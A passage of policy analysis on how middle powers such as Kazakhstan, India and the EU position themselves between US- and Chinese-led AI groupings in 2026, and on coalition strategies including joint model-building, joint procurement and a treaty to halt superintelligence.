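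Kazakhstan's government hopes Pax Silica will bring technology partnerships, high-tech manufacturing jobs and a place in AI supply chains. Earlier in 2026 it signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, to build a "data center valley". At Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt, the full amount would pay for about a third of a gigawatt, more than the UAE campus planned to have running by the end of the year. Kazakhstan also hopes to gain a say in regional and global AI standards through WAICO. Kazakh officials put Chinese direct investment in 2025 at a record $2.8 billion, and Xi met President Tokayev in July to discuss more cooperation.

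Kazakhstan's case is weaker evidence than it seems for the value of joining both WAICO and Pax Silica. The record Chinese investment came before WAICO existed. Cheap power can explain Nvidia's interest, and the deal may have been a reason for Kazakhstan to join Pax Silica rather than a reward for joining. The only clear benefit of the two memberships so far is a seat in each grouping.

In return, the American side asks Kazakhstan to end any substantive role in WAICO. Kazakhstan might lose little by agreeing while WAICO does little, but it would publicly snub China, a neighbour that invests heavily in the country. Refusing could endanger the data-centre project, because Washington controls exports of Nvidia's chips. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, describes her country's position as very precarious, although she also told the Associated Press that "everyone is hedging". In late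 October Kazakhstan still belonged to both groupings. It did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, but neither did the EU or any of the other countries that had joined in June, so its absence was probably not a punishment.

### Other swing states

Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs to sign the WAICO agreement. The country is the world's largest nickel producer, and in July 2025 it had agreed a trade framework with the United States that included lifting restrictions on critical mineral exports. Indonesia can therefore sell minerals to American buyers without belonging to Pax Silica. This arrangement would stop working if Washington began to favour minerals from Pax Silica members, which would be one natural use of a supply-chain grouping.

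Brazil was a guest at the G7 summit in France in June and a founding member of WAICO a month later. Vietnam waited until 31 July to sign and did so through its chargé d'affaires in Beijing, although Brunei and Togo sent ministers to the same ceremony. A signatory's rank proves little, but sending a junior official would suit a government that wants to be a member without drawing attention from the United States, Vietnam's largest export market.

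These governments had one other forum in 2026 that didn't require them to take sides, the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which all 193 UN members could attend in Geneva in July. Several participants in a later discussion recorded by Tanner and colleagues saw it as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. In the consultations, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The dialogue let these states say what they needed, but the UN has no chips or frontier models to hand out, so it could not replace either power as a supplier. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session.

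### India between summit and supply chain

India used its AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 to present itself as a convener. The summit was the fourth in a global series on AI and the first held in the Global South. More than eighty countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration on sharing AI's benefits more widely. The United States had refused to sign the statement from the previous summit, in Paris, so getting both powers to endorse the same text was a diplomatic success, although it was easier because the declaration was non-binding.

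India signed the Pax Silica Declaration on the summit's last day. Relations with Washington were recovering after a year in which US tariffs on many Indian goods had reached 50 percent. *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026) cites access to American technology as another reason for signing. In January 2025 the Biden administration had put India in a second tier of countries that needed licences for advanced chips. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, and Pax Silica went further by promising partners access to every layer of American AI technology. Less than two years after being put in the second tier, India was one of the ten signatories in San Francisco.

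India has not joined WAICO, although its fellow BRICS members Brazil, Russia, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Iran have. American pressure may have had little to do with this. India has a disputed border with China, where soldiers on both sides died in a 2020 clash, and it banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps soon afterwards. Bhandari expects that if India shut Chinese companies out of its AI supply chain, it would do so for its own reasons, as it did with Huawei's telecoms equipment.

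India therefore belongs to the American grouping but hedges against depending on it too much. Bhandari wrote in March that the US should assure partners that it would not arbitrarily withdraw technology they had adopted. Three months later, the order against Anthropic's models showed why partners need that assurance.

#### Compute and models at home

By early 2026 the Indian government's AI programme offered researchers and start-ups about 38,000 AI chips at subsidised prices. If each were as powerful as an H100, the pool would have less than half the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia and about 3 percent of Colossus 2's. At the summit, the Indian start-up Sarvam AI presented a model with 105 billion parameters, trained in India and designed to work well in Indian languages. Such models can help a government provide public services in many languages without sending citizens' data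 abroad, but they are far from the frontier.

The programme also runs on American technology. Bhandari notes that its computing power comes from Nvidia's and Google's chips, and gives India modest ratings on nearly every part of the AI stack. One exception is electrical equipment, since Indian firms are among the ten largest suppliers of switchgear and backup power systems for data centres. Neither product is a chokepoint, because buyers have other suppliers.

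India can't easily play the United States and China against each other as chip suppliers, because only the United States has many chips to sell. American export controls have left Chinese chipmakers short of capacity, and they sell most of their output in China. Indian firms might otherwise turn to Chinese hardware, since they often prefer cheap equipment to the Indian-made equipment their government favours.

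#### Can India set terms?

Foreign companies are keen to invest in India. In late 2025 Google promised $15 billion over five years, mostly for a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam; Microsoft promised $17.5 billion over four years; and Amazon promised $35 billion by 2030 for all its Indian businesses. The total is about a tenth of what the largest American technology companies are spending on compute in 2026 alone.

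The terms of this investment suggest that India has more leverage over access to its own market than over where companies build data centres that serve the world. In its February 2026 budget, the government offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell worldwide from Indian data centres, provided they sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller. India could require the reseller because companies can't get the same customers anywhere else. It had to offer a tax break to attract the data centres, since companies could build them in Finland or Canada instead.

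India's AI users give it less power than their number suggests. In November 2025 OpenAI made one of its paid ChatGPT plans free in India for a year. The offer shows how much OpenAI wants Indian users, but also that many of them bring in little money yet. They would give India more power if Indian companies came to rely on AI for paid work, or if the users' data proved hard to replace.

Talent gives India even less leverage. Indian engineers work throughout the American AI industry, and the Indian government can't recall them. India's large workforce at home attracts foreign research offices, which may train people who later start Indian companies, but this takes longer than the races in most AI scenarios. Although India can set rules for AI companies operating there, it can't yet ensure its own access to the best chips and models.

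### What each strategy costs

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, describes the main strategies open to states like these. One is to pool resources with other middle powers, while a state pursues the others alone. The last row below is part of the paper's advice on hedging, but some governments treat it as a separate strategy.

| Strategy | What a state hopes to get | What it costs |
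|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Leverage from making something that others need | Large bets on what the industry will need in the 2030s, and the risk that a foreign company buys the result |
| Align | Quick access to the best technology | Little room to object if the patron changes course, and exclusion from the rival's technology and markets |
| Hedge | The ability to switch suppliers | Experts who can make different countries' systems work together, and suspicion from every supplier |
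| Build at home in critical fields | Control over systems for defence and essential services | Money and skilled staff, with dependence on foreigners for everything else |

A country that specialises successfully can still lose its best companies to foreign buyers. Britain produced DeepMind, one of the world's best AI laboratories, and let Google buy it in 2014 for over $500 million. Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss and recommends that governments take the power to block such sales.

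Chatham House's example of successful alignment is the UAE, which gave up independence in exchange for a privileged place in American AI projects. It advises states that align to put the terms in writing, including when the patron may suspend access, and to keep enough expertise at home to leave if the terms get worse. India has no such written guarantee in Pax Silica.

On this account, hedging works best for countries such as Singapore and Japan, which have deep technical expertise and face no immediate threat to their existence. Kazakhstan has much less expertise and lies between Russia and China. Chatham House mostly uses "hedging" to mean buying from several suppliers. Japan's suppliers are largely American and Japanese, so its hedging reduces dependence on any one company more than it keeps Japan between the two powers. Kazakhstan instead hedges through memberships, which are easy to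 acquire but visible to both sides. A government that bought from both powers but joined neither power's grouping might attract less pressure.

### What the great powers mean by winning

Whether any of these strategies remains available may depend on Washington and Beijing. Anton Leicht, who also co-wrote *The AI Divide*, argues in AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) that it depends on what the great powers think winning the AI race means.

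If the United States and China want military victory, they will guard their best AI systems and share them only with countries that are both indispensable and able to keep secrets. Every other country must find a patron or go without. If they want economic victory, they will try to sell as much AI as possible, and a country with money or a useful niche can buy from both. Leicht compares this position to the way India stays on tolerable terms with China while its own economy becomes more integrated with America's. If they instead use access to AI to build spheres of influence, they will sell widely but make exclusive deals.

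Three technical questions affect which aim makes sense. Secrecy is more worthwhile if AI is mainly useful for war, if rivals take a long time to copy the best models, and if American chips remain scarce. In July 2025, Leicht thought the evidence on copying and chips was mixed.

Middle powers face the hardest case if the United States keeps its best models for trusted partners while China, unable to catch up at the frontier, spreads cheap and open systems as widely as it can. A middle power can then make major political concessions to get the best AI, or take the cheaper kind and risk finding out later that it isn't good enough.

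Much of what happened in 2026 fits this case. Washington cut off foreigners' access to two models in June and drafted its letter in August, while Beijing promised open models to the world. But American policy was less consistent than the theory suggests, since Washington soon lifted the June order and eased chip exports to the UAE. American officials seem to want to restrict access for security while still selling widely, and swing states benefit from their indecision.

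### Why open models make neutrality easier but WAICO less attractive

Chatham House notes that open-weight models make hedging more practical because a government can adapt several of them to its own languages without relying on one supplier. They also affect the choice between the two groupings. Suppose the American grouping gives a member state chips and investment worth 5 points and models worth 5, while China's grouping gives investment and training worth 2 and models worth 4. Suppose also that Chinese models add nothing for a state that already has American ones.

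| The state joins | Anyone can download Chinese models | Only WAICO members can use them |
|---|---|---|
| Both groupings | 12 | 12 |
| The American grouping only | 10 | 10 |
| The Chinese grouping only | 6 | 6 |
| Neither | 4 | 0 |

If China restricted its models to members, joining WAICO would add 6 points for a state that would otherwise belong to neither grouping. If the models are open, joining adds only 2, because the state can use them without being a member. Releasing the models openly therefore makes it easier for states to stay neutral, but it also removes the best reason China can give them to join.

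Open models also make it safer to side with Washington. If the United States withdrew its models from an aligned state, the state would fall from 10 points to 9 if it could switch to open Chinese models, but to 5 if it could not. An American ally that keeps a Chinese model in reserve is partly protected against another order like the one in June.

A state forced to choose in this example would side with the United States, by 10 points to 6. If Chinese investment were worth 7 points instead of 2, the state would choose China, 11 to 10, unless Washington improved its offer. Chinese railways, mines and factories therefore give a swing state more bargaining power with Washington than Chinese models do. Kazakhstan has plenty of Chinese investment, which may be why Washington has not yet made it choose.

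The insurance is limited because most of the chips needed to run the models are still American, and Chinese companies could stop publishing their best models or fall further behind the frontier.

### Harder blocs or higher prices?

Only Kazakhstan is known to belong to both WAICO and Pax Silica, though about five countries would if they had joined at random. Most of this separation is older than AI. Japan would not have joined a Chinese-led organisation in any case, nor Cuba or Iran an American one. The overlap is a better guide to the pressure to choose a side among countries that have good relations with both powers. Several of these countries have joined one grouping and kept economic ties with the other side. Indonesia and Brazil joined WAICO while keeping close economic ties with the United States, and Singapore belongs to Pax Silica but trades heavily with China.

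More than a hundred of the UN's 193 members belong to neither Pax Silica nor WAICO, even if the EU's signature counts for all its member states. Both groupings are also loosely organized, since Pax Silica's declarations are not binding and WAICO has barely begun operating. In Wayman's terms, the world has two dominant AI powers but still many intermediaries.

Even so, American policy is moving towards harder blocs. Within a year, officials went from saying that Pax Silica was not meant to isolate anyone to saying that its partners could not take a substantive part in its rival. The San Francisco Declaration also created an inner group with firmer commitments. If that group's members start to share technology only with one another, countries outside it will be at a greater disadvantage than they are now.

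Third states have also won better terms, but to different degrees. India and the UAE got better treatment over chips than under the Biden administration while moving closer to Washington. Kazakhstan is the only one that has tried to benefit from both sides at once, and it now faces the clearest demand to stop. So far, states have gained more from having a Chinese alternative available than from formally joining it.

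Nothing in this record suggests that swing states could decide which country reaches the frontier first. Minerals are a possible exception, but several countries can usually mine the same metal, and China's dominance of refining gives it more leverage than Kazakhstan or Indonesia has. Swing states have more influence over whose systems the rest of the world uses. Their choices would matter if progress were slow and copying easy, as in the *Foreign Affairs* scenario where the two powers compete mainly for adoption, but would hardly matter in *AI 2027*.

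Washington's demand will matter more once WAICO has leaders, a budget and projects, because its members will then find it harder to claim they are not taking a substantive part in it. Kazakhstan may be the first test of whether the United States would give up a supplier of minerals and electricity to enforce the demand.

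## Can middle powers act together?

When a government bargains alone with Washington or Beijing, the great power can often find another country that offers the same thing on easier terms. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Mark Carney said that the countries in between could "compete with each other for favour" or combine (quoted in Asialink's *The promise of a middle-power alliance*). He proposed forming a separate coalition for each issue, among partners with enough in common to act, and the former British foreign secretary William Hague (2026) endorses this method.

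A coalition of middle powers could build a frontier AI model together, bargain jointly for access to American models, buy and use AI together, or press the great powers to stop developing superintelligence. Each of these aims needs different members and can fail for different reasons.

### What governments did in 2026

Most of the joint steps so far have been small. In April the Canadian developer Cohere and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha struck a deal that Fortune (2026) presented as a sign of a growing counterweight to the United States and China. On 28 April Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work on AI security with France, Germany and Canada, but that this should not be seen as weakening its relationship with the United States (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI*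 (McElroy, 2026) connects Carney's September visit to Europe with the search for a way around American control. Canada had already become the first country outside the EU to join SAFE, the EU's defence-purchasing programme (RUSI, *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*).

The larger sums are in national or EU programmes. On 30 July the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), up to €10 billion of public money, about half of it from the EU budget, is meant to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. In Japan, 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, a project the government selected to develop AI models for robots and industry. South Korea funds competing groups of domestic companies. Britain has a Sovereign AI Fund and plans an AI taskforce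 modelled on the unit that bought its Covid vaccines.

None of these programmes commits several governments to paying for one frontier model. The separate coalitions Carney prefers may make agreement easier, but they also let each government join only those that require little of it.

### Building a frontier model together

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), written by 29 researchers including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the most detailed case for a joint model. It focuses on "AI bridge powers", countries with considerable talent, data and computing capacity but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone. Importing models or adopting open ones would leave these countries dependent on others, while separate national champions would each have to pay for the same infrastructure. Abecassis and colleagues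 conclude that only a partnership could reach the frontier and protect its members' sovereignty at an affordable cost.

Pooling makes sense for training because a developer pays to train a model once, however many countries use it, while the cost of running the model rises with the number of users. But the members start with little computing power to pool. In October 2025 the known AI clusters of the G7 countries other than the United States had the computing power of about 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The blueprint relied on five European gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, but Brookings now expects the first to open in about mid-2028.

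The blueprint's best-known figure is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues think a well-funded project with an inspiring mission could "call home" many of them.

The count is generous because it includes anyone on Google Scholar's list of the most-cited researchers tagged "machine learning" who meets either condition. A French researcher who has spent twenty years in California and an American working in Toronto both count. Citations also favour older academic work over recent experience of training very large models, much of which companies keep secret. The figure is therefore compatible with the finding that the United States and China employ 70 percent of the world's top machine-learning researchers. It shows that the partnership would have many researchers to approach, but not how many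 of them would join.

The proposed organisation would have a few core facilities, fewer than it has member states, so that researchers work in large groups. Much as states share the costs of the physics laboratory CERN, members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and receive rights to the models in proportion. Governments would oversee the partnership, but its appointed leaders would run it without waiting for consensus. Because frontier developers protect their methods mainly through secrecy rather than patents, members would also need rules for sharing secrets. Sharing them could be hard to reconcile with open participation, since a member that left would take what it had learned.

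#### What it would cost

The blueprint projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. At their 2026 rate of spending, the five largest American spenders would cover the cost of that cluster in about eleven days. The projections extrapolate from past trends and exclude staff costs for the training runs. They also cover only one run or one cluster, while a developer needs several of each and a great deal of computing for experiments.

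Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates a much higher cost for a joint project, about $500 billion over four years. He argues that if frontier AI is decisive and Washington is unreliable, the only sure protection is to own a frontier model. He had earlier advised against such a project in *Import Imperatives*, warning that building models at all costs would waste money on a low-margin part of the industry where the winner takes most of the gains. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models led him to take the idea more seriously.

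| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, in data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to keep voters and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up at American companies | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Temporary computing before the data centres open | $25 billion |
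| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to American AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht says the figures are rough. The number of chips alone is six times that in the five gigafactories the blueprint relied on. He has also said the cost will rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

Leicht considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely members, and doubts that Britain, Japan and South Korea would join, given their security ties to Washington. The three likely members could afford $500 billion over four years, which is about half a percent of their combined output each year. But Leicht doesn't expect even them to pay, since their treasuries would be borrowing heavily for a speculative project with no clear business case.

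They would also need American permission to buy the chips, which are American. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials if Washington blocks the sale. The project would also need American coding agents until it had built its own, and Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones.

Money and chips may not be enough either. Meta has had both and still struggled at the frontier, which the blueprint attributes partly to a shortage of leading researchers. xAI has rented computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

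#### Is second place worth having?

In their blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues say that even a partnership that missed the frontier would bring researchers home, produce good datasets and lower the cost of building applications. Leicht replies that a developer a few months behind solves the wrong problem. If Washington cuts off access to the best models, followers can no longer study them and will fall further behind, and if it doesn't, countries are better off importing them.

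Leicht's objection is strong for military uses, where an opponent with a better model may win. It is weaker for hospitals or tax offices, which mainly need a model that nobody can switch off. But Chinese open-weight models already offer much of that protection almost for free, so a second-rate joint model would be worth paying for mostly where governments won't trust a Chinese one.

Building a frontier model would also take time. Leicht thinks the project might deploy one within two years of its launch if things go well, so a coalition that started in early 2027 would be ready in 2029. Winter-Levy and colleagues point out that reliance on ever more compute could produce both rapid progress and a large lead for the front-runner. A coalition would then have the most to gain from reaching the frontier, but would also find it hardest to reach.

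### Bargaining jointly for access

In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, guywj calls *The Moonshot* the best thing written on the subject but worries that it amounts to a case for doing nothing. Bargaining for access to American models would cost far less than replacing them.

Middle powers could make a modest request. Like Tom Davidson of Forethought, Leicht proposes that they trade data centres and supplies for access to AI on the same commercial terms as American customers. But he would have them sign contracts with AI companies instead of the US government, because an unrelated quarrel could end a treaty with Washington, and companies with investments abroad would lobby against restrictions.

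A contract of this kind would not have stopped the June order, which bound Anthropic regardless of what it had promised its customers. It might have shortened the order or won an exemption for allies. But Washington's conditions for lifting the order concerned security, so there is little evidence that foreign customers mattered.

Analysts disagree about how hard the coalition should press. Leicht would have it threaten to withhold chipmaking supplies only to protect the joint project, and he concedes that the threat would use up much of the coalition's leverage. Brookings opposes using these supplies to apply pressure at all, because that would invite the confrontation a coalition should avoid. It would rather make each side's dependence on the other more visible, so that both have a reason for restraint. This is safer for the suppliers, but it leaves Washington to decide how much restraint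 to show.

Britain shows how easily joint bargaining gives way to separate bargaining. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees British start-ups that design AI hardware, such as Fractile and OLIX, as something the country could offer the United States. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* proposes that the planned taskforce make Britain's continued access serve the interests of both Washington and the AI companies, while preparing the country to cope without it. Both plans are sensible for Britain, but neither requires cooperation with France or Canada. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) warns that a strategy based only on closeness to the United States looks less and less sensible, and its *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help other middle powers cooperate.

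A coalition could borrow the most-favoured-nation clause from trade agreements. Each member would refuse any access deal that did not extend the same terms to the others. Washington could then no longer favour one member alone, because a concession to Britain would also go to Canada and the EU. The clause would work only if members turned down good offers, and those with the most to offer in return would have the least reason to sign it.

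Washington may also object to the coalition itself. Brookings notes that the State Department's August draft letter rules out "duplicative" initiatives without naming China, so the wording could cover a group of allies that doesn't involve China.

### Buying and using AI together

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), published four months before the June order, argued that middle powers should give up on building frontier AI and compete to adapt it to their economies and governments. Unlike the poorest countries, they have working bureaucracies and industries to transform. They would have to reform public services, find bottlenecks in the AI economy that their companies could occupy, and support workers as income shifts from wages to capital and from their economies to the countries that build AI. The strategy relied on imported models, which exposed it to the kind of order Washington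 issued in June, and Leicht and Ball made secure access to those models one of their central questions.

Most of this work is domestic; Germany, for example, can reform its tax offices without Japan's help. A coalition is more useful for creating a market large enough to support suppliers from its member countries, and Brookings has the most developed plan for doing this.

That plan concentrates on AI for factories, robots and infrastructure, where American companies are less dominant than in general-purpose models. China is a formidable competitor here. In 2024 it installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots and had about 2 million in operation, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan. Brookings therefore advises middle powers against competing on price. It suggests they focus on hospitals, power grids, ports, railways and defence, where buyers care which country's laws the supplier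 must obey and may refuse a Chinese system however cheap it is.

The main instrument would be binding joint procurement. For several years, participating governments would commit a fixed share of their purchases in certain categories to systems that meet common security and reliability requirements. Japanese and South Korean companies could compete for European contracts, and vice versa. A company with guaranteed orders can borrow against them, as Airbus could with its launch customers. Early use would also produce the operating data that industrial AI needs.

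EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, works and services. One percent of that is €20 billion, twice the public money behind the gigafactory tender, and governments have already budgeted this money. Spending it would not require unanimous agreement among EU members, as new common taxes or a larger EU budget would. World Trade Organization rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, so Brookings would rely on the rules' security exceptions and set conditions based on performance and reciprocity instead of nationality.

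Procurement would cover only part of the cost. Brookings estimates that a credible programme would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national instruments can plausibly supply only tens of billions. The total is of the same order as the cost of Leicht's frontier laboratory, but unlike with the laboratory, governments could stop halfway and still have working railways and hospital systems.

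Brookings proposes starting with one project built around Noetra and letting other countries join later. Members would get access to shared infrastructure in return for what they contributed, and major decisions would need a large majority, so no single country could block them. Gaia-X, a European effort to create shared cloud infrastructure, is the cautionary example. It produced years of standards work but no competitor to the American companies, partly because nobody was responsible for delivering a product.

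Even a successful programme would leave its members dependent on American chips. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors. It expects a general model that handles several kinds of data around the 2028 fiscal year and one designed for robots around 2030. On that timetable, joint procurement could improve the members' position in a slow contest over using AI, but it would barely affect a fast race to build it.

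### Pressing the great powers to stop

Some campaigners want middle powers to prevent superintelligence. In Conjecture's model of the AI race, these countries are left hoping that the winning superpower will respect their sovereignty. Conjecture and ControlAI, another AI safety organisation, have since published a plan for middle powers to escape that position without waiting for the superpowers to cooperate.

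Countries would sign a binding agreement that takes effect once its members represent at least 20 percent of both the world's economy and its population. Members would accept inspections and limits on AI research like those Scher and colleagues designed for an agreement led by the United States and China. They would restrict exports of AI chips and software to non-members and refuse to import AI services from them.

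The penalties would become harsher as an outsider's research became more dangerous:

1. Tighter export controls.
2. Sanctions on particular companies or people.
3. Broad trade embargoes.
4. Complete economic isolation.
5. In extreme cases, a claimed right of self-defence, on the grounds that the research is an imminent threat comparable to an armed attack.

The agreement would tie each penalty to a published limit, and all members would impose it together. An outsider could then see in advance what would trigger a penalty, and could not easily single out one member for retaliation. The trade restrictions are meant to draw in more members until one superpower joins in order to isolate the other.

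The population threshold is harder to meet than the economic one. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have roughly 30 percent of the world's output but only about 9 percent of its people. Adding India would meet the threshold. Without India, the group would need roughly Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan combined. These countries have less leverage over chips and more to lose from a trade war, and India has just moved closer to Washington.

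In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht praises the plan for its honesty about what it would take to stop a superpower, but sees no way that Washington would let other countries dictate its AI policy. Resisting them would be popular at home, and American leaders regard control over AI development as a strategic necessity.

Another objection is that a government expecting superintelligence within two to five years might accept enormous economic losses for the chance of a decisive advantage. One of the plan's supporters concedes this but argues that severe economic measures could still slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers prepared a military deterrent. Adding a military deterrent would bring the plan closer to deterrence by sabotage, with the same risks of false alarm and retaliation.

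Verification would not solve this problem, because a superpower that refused to join could build superintelligence openly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that detecting hidden violations does not prevent open ones.

A chip embargo on both powers would also be lopsided, mostly hurting the United States, because American allies already withhold the most advanced chipmaking machines from China. Washington would have good reason to see it as help for Beijing. To be even-handed, the coalition would need a separate way to restrain China, but its members have much less to withhold from Chinese AI developers than from American ones.

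### The temptation of a separate deal

In every version of the coalition, members have a reason to leave. Washington could offer one country chips, data centres or exemptions from export controls, and threaten another with tariffs or reduced military cooperation. Leicht doubts that Britain would refuse a good enough offer.

The problem resembles a stag hunt more than a prisoners' dilemma. In the stag hunt, a standard example in game theory, hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Each hunter prefers the stag if the others can be trusted to stay.

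Suppose that a joint project costs each member 4 points and gives each 10 if it succeeds, but fails if anyone leaves. Washington offers a deal worth 5 to any member that leaves. If everyone stays, each gains 6, which is better than the deal. But a member that stays when another leaves loses its 4 points, so it needs to be 90 percent sure that all the others will stay. If members pay in advance and can't get their money back, leaving gains them only 1 point after subtracting the payment, and they need to be only 50 percent sure.

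| How sure a member must be of each partner | Two partners | Five partners |
|---|---|---|
| A member that leaves avoids the cost | 95% | 98% |
| A member that leaves loses what it paid | 71% | 87% |

These invented figures support two of Leicht's recommendations: start with a few committed members, and make most contributions impossible to withdraw. Contributing in advance also makes the coalition harder to break up, because Washington has to offer a member more than 10 points to leave, instead of more than 6. But Washington needs to persuade only one member if the project can't survive without all of them.

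Some coalitions could survive a departure, and it matters a great deal who departs.

| Aim | A small member leaves | A key chip supplier leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Build a frontier model | The others pay more | The project loses much of its protection against a chip cut-off |
| Bargain for access | Little changes | The coalition has much less to offer or withhold |
| Buy AI together | The market shrinks slightly | Buyers lose one supplier and keep the rest |
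| Stop superintelligence | The embargo becomes harder to enforce | The embargo probably fails |

Joint purchasing is the most robust form of cooperation among middle powers because its benefits don't depend on every country staying in. It also requires the smallest concession from the United States, which would lose some sales but not control of frontier AI.

In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman is sceptical of the wider project. He argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. He wrote the column shortly after the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at a summit that produced no significant agreement.

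The coalition's best reply is that the dependence is mutual and that its members can reduce their own dependence without ending it. American AI companies need European, Japanese and South Korean supplies, and countries with portable systems and several suppliers would suffer less from another order like the one in June. Abecassis and colleagues also argue against waiting, because a coalition that starts now keeps the option of a larger effort later.

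That reply works better for Europe, Japan and South Korea as a group than for each of them separately. The United States depends mainly on a few chip-supplying countries, which can expect the best separate offers. To keep them in the group, the other members would have to provide something Washington can't easily match, most plausibly access to Europe's €2 trillion of public contracts. So far, the EU has proposed only a modest step in that direction. Its Cloud and AI Development Act, published in draft in June 2026, would let public buyers consider more than price when choosing AI and cloud services, but would not require them to buy from any particular supplier.
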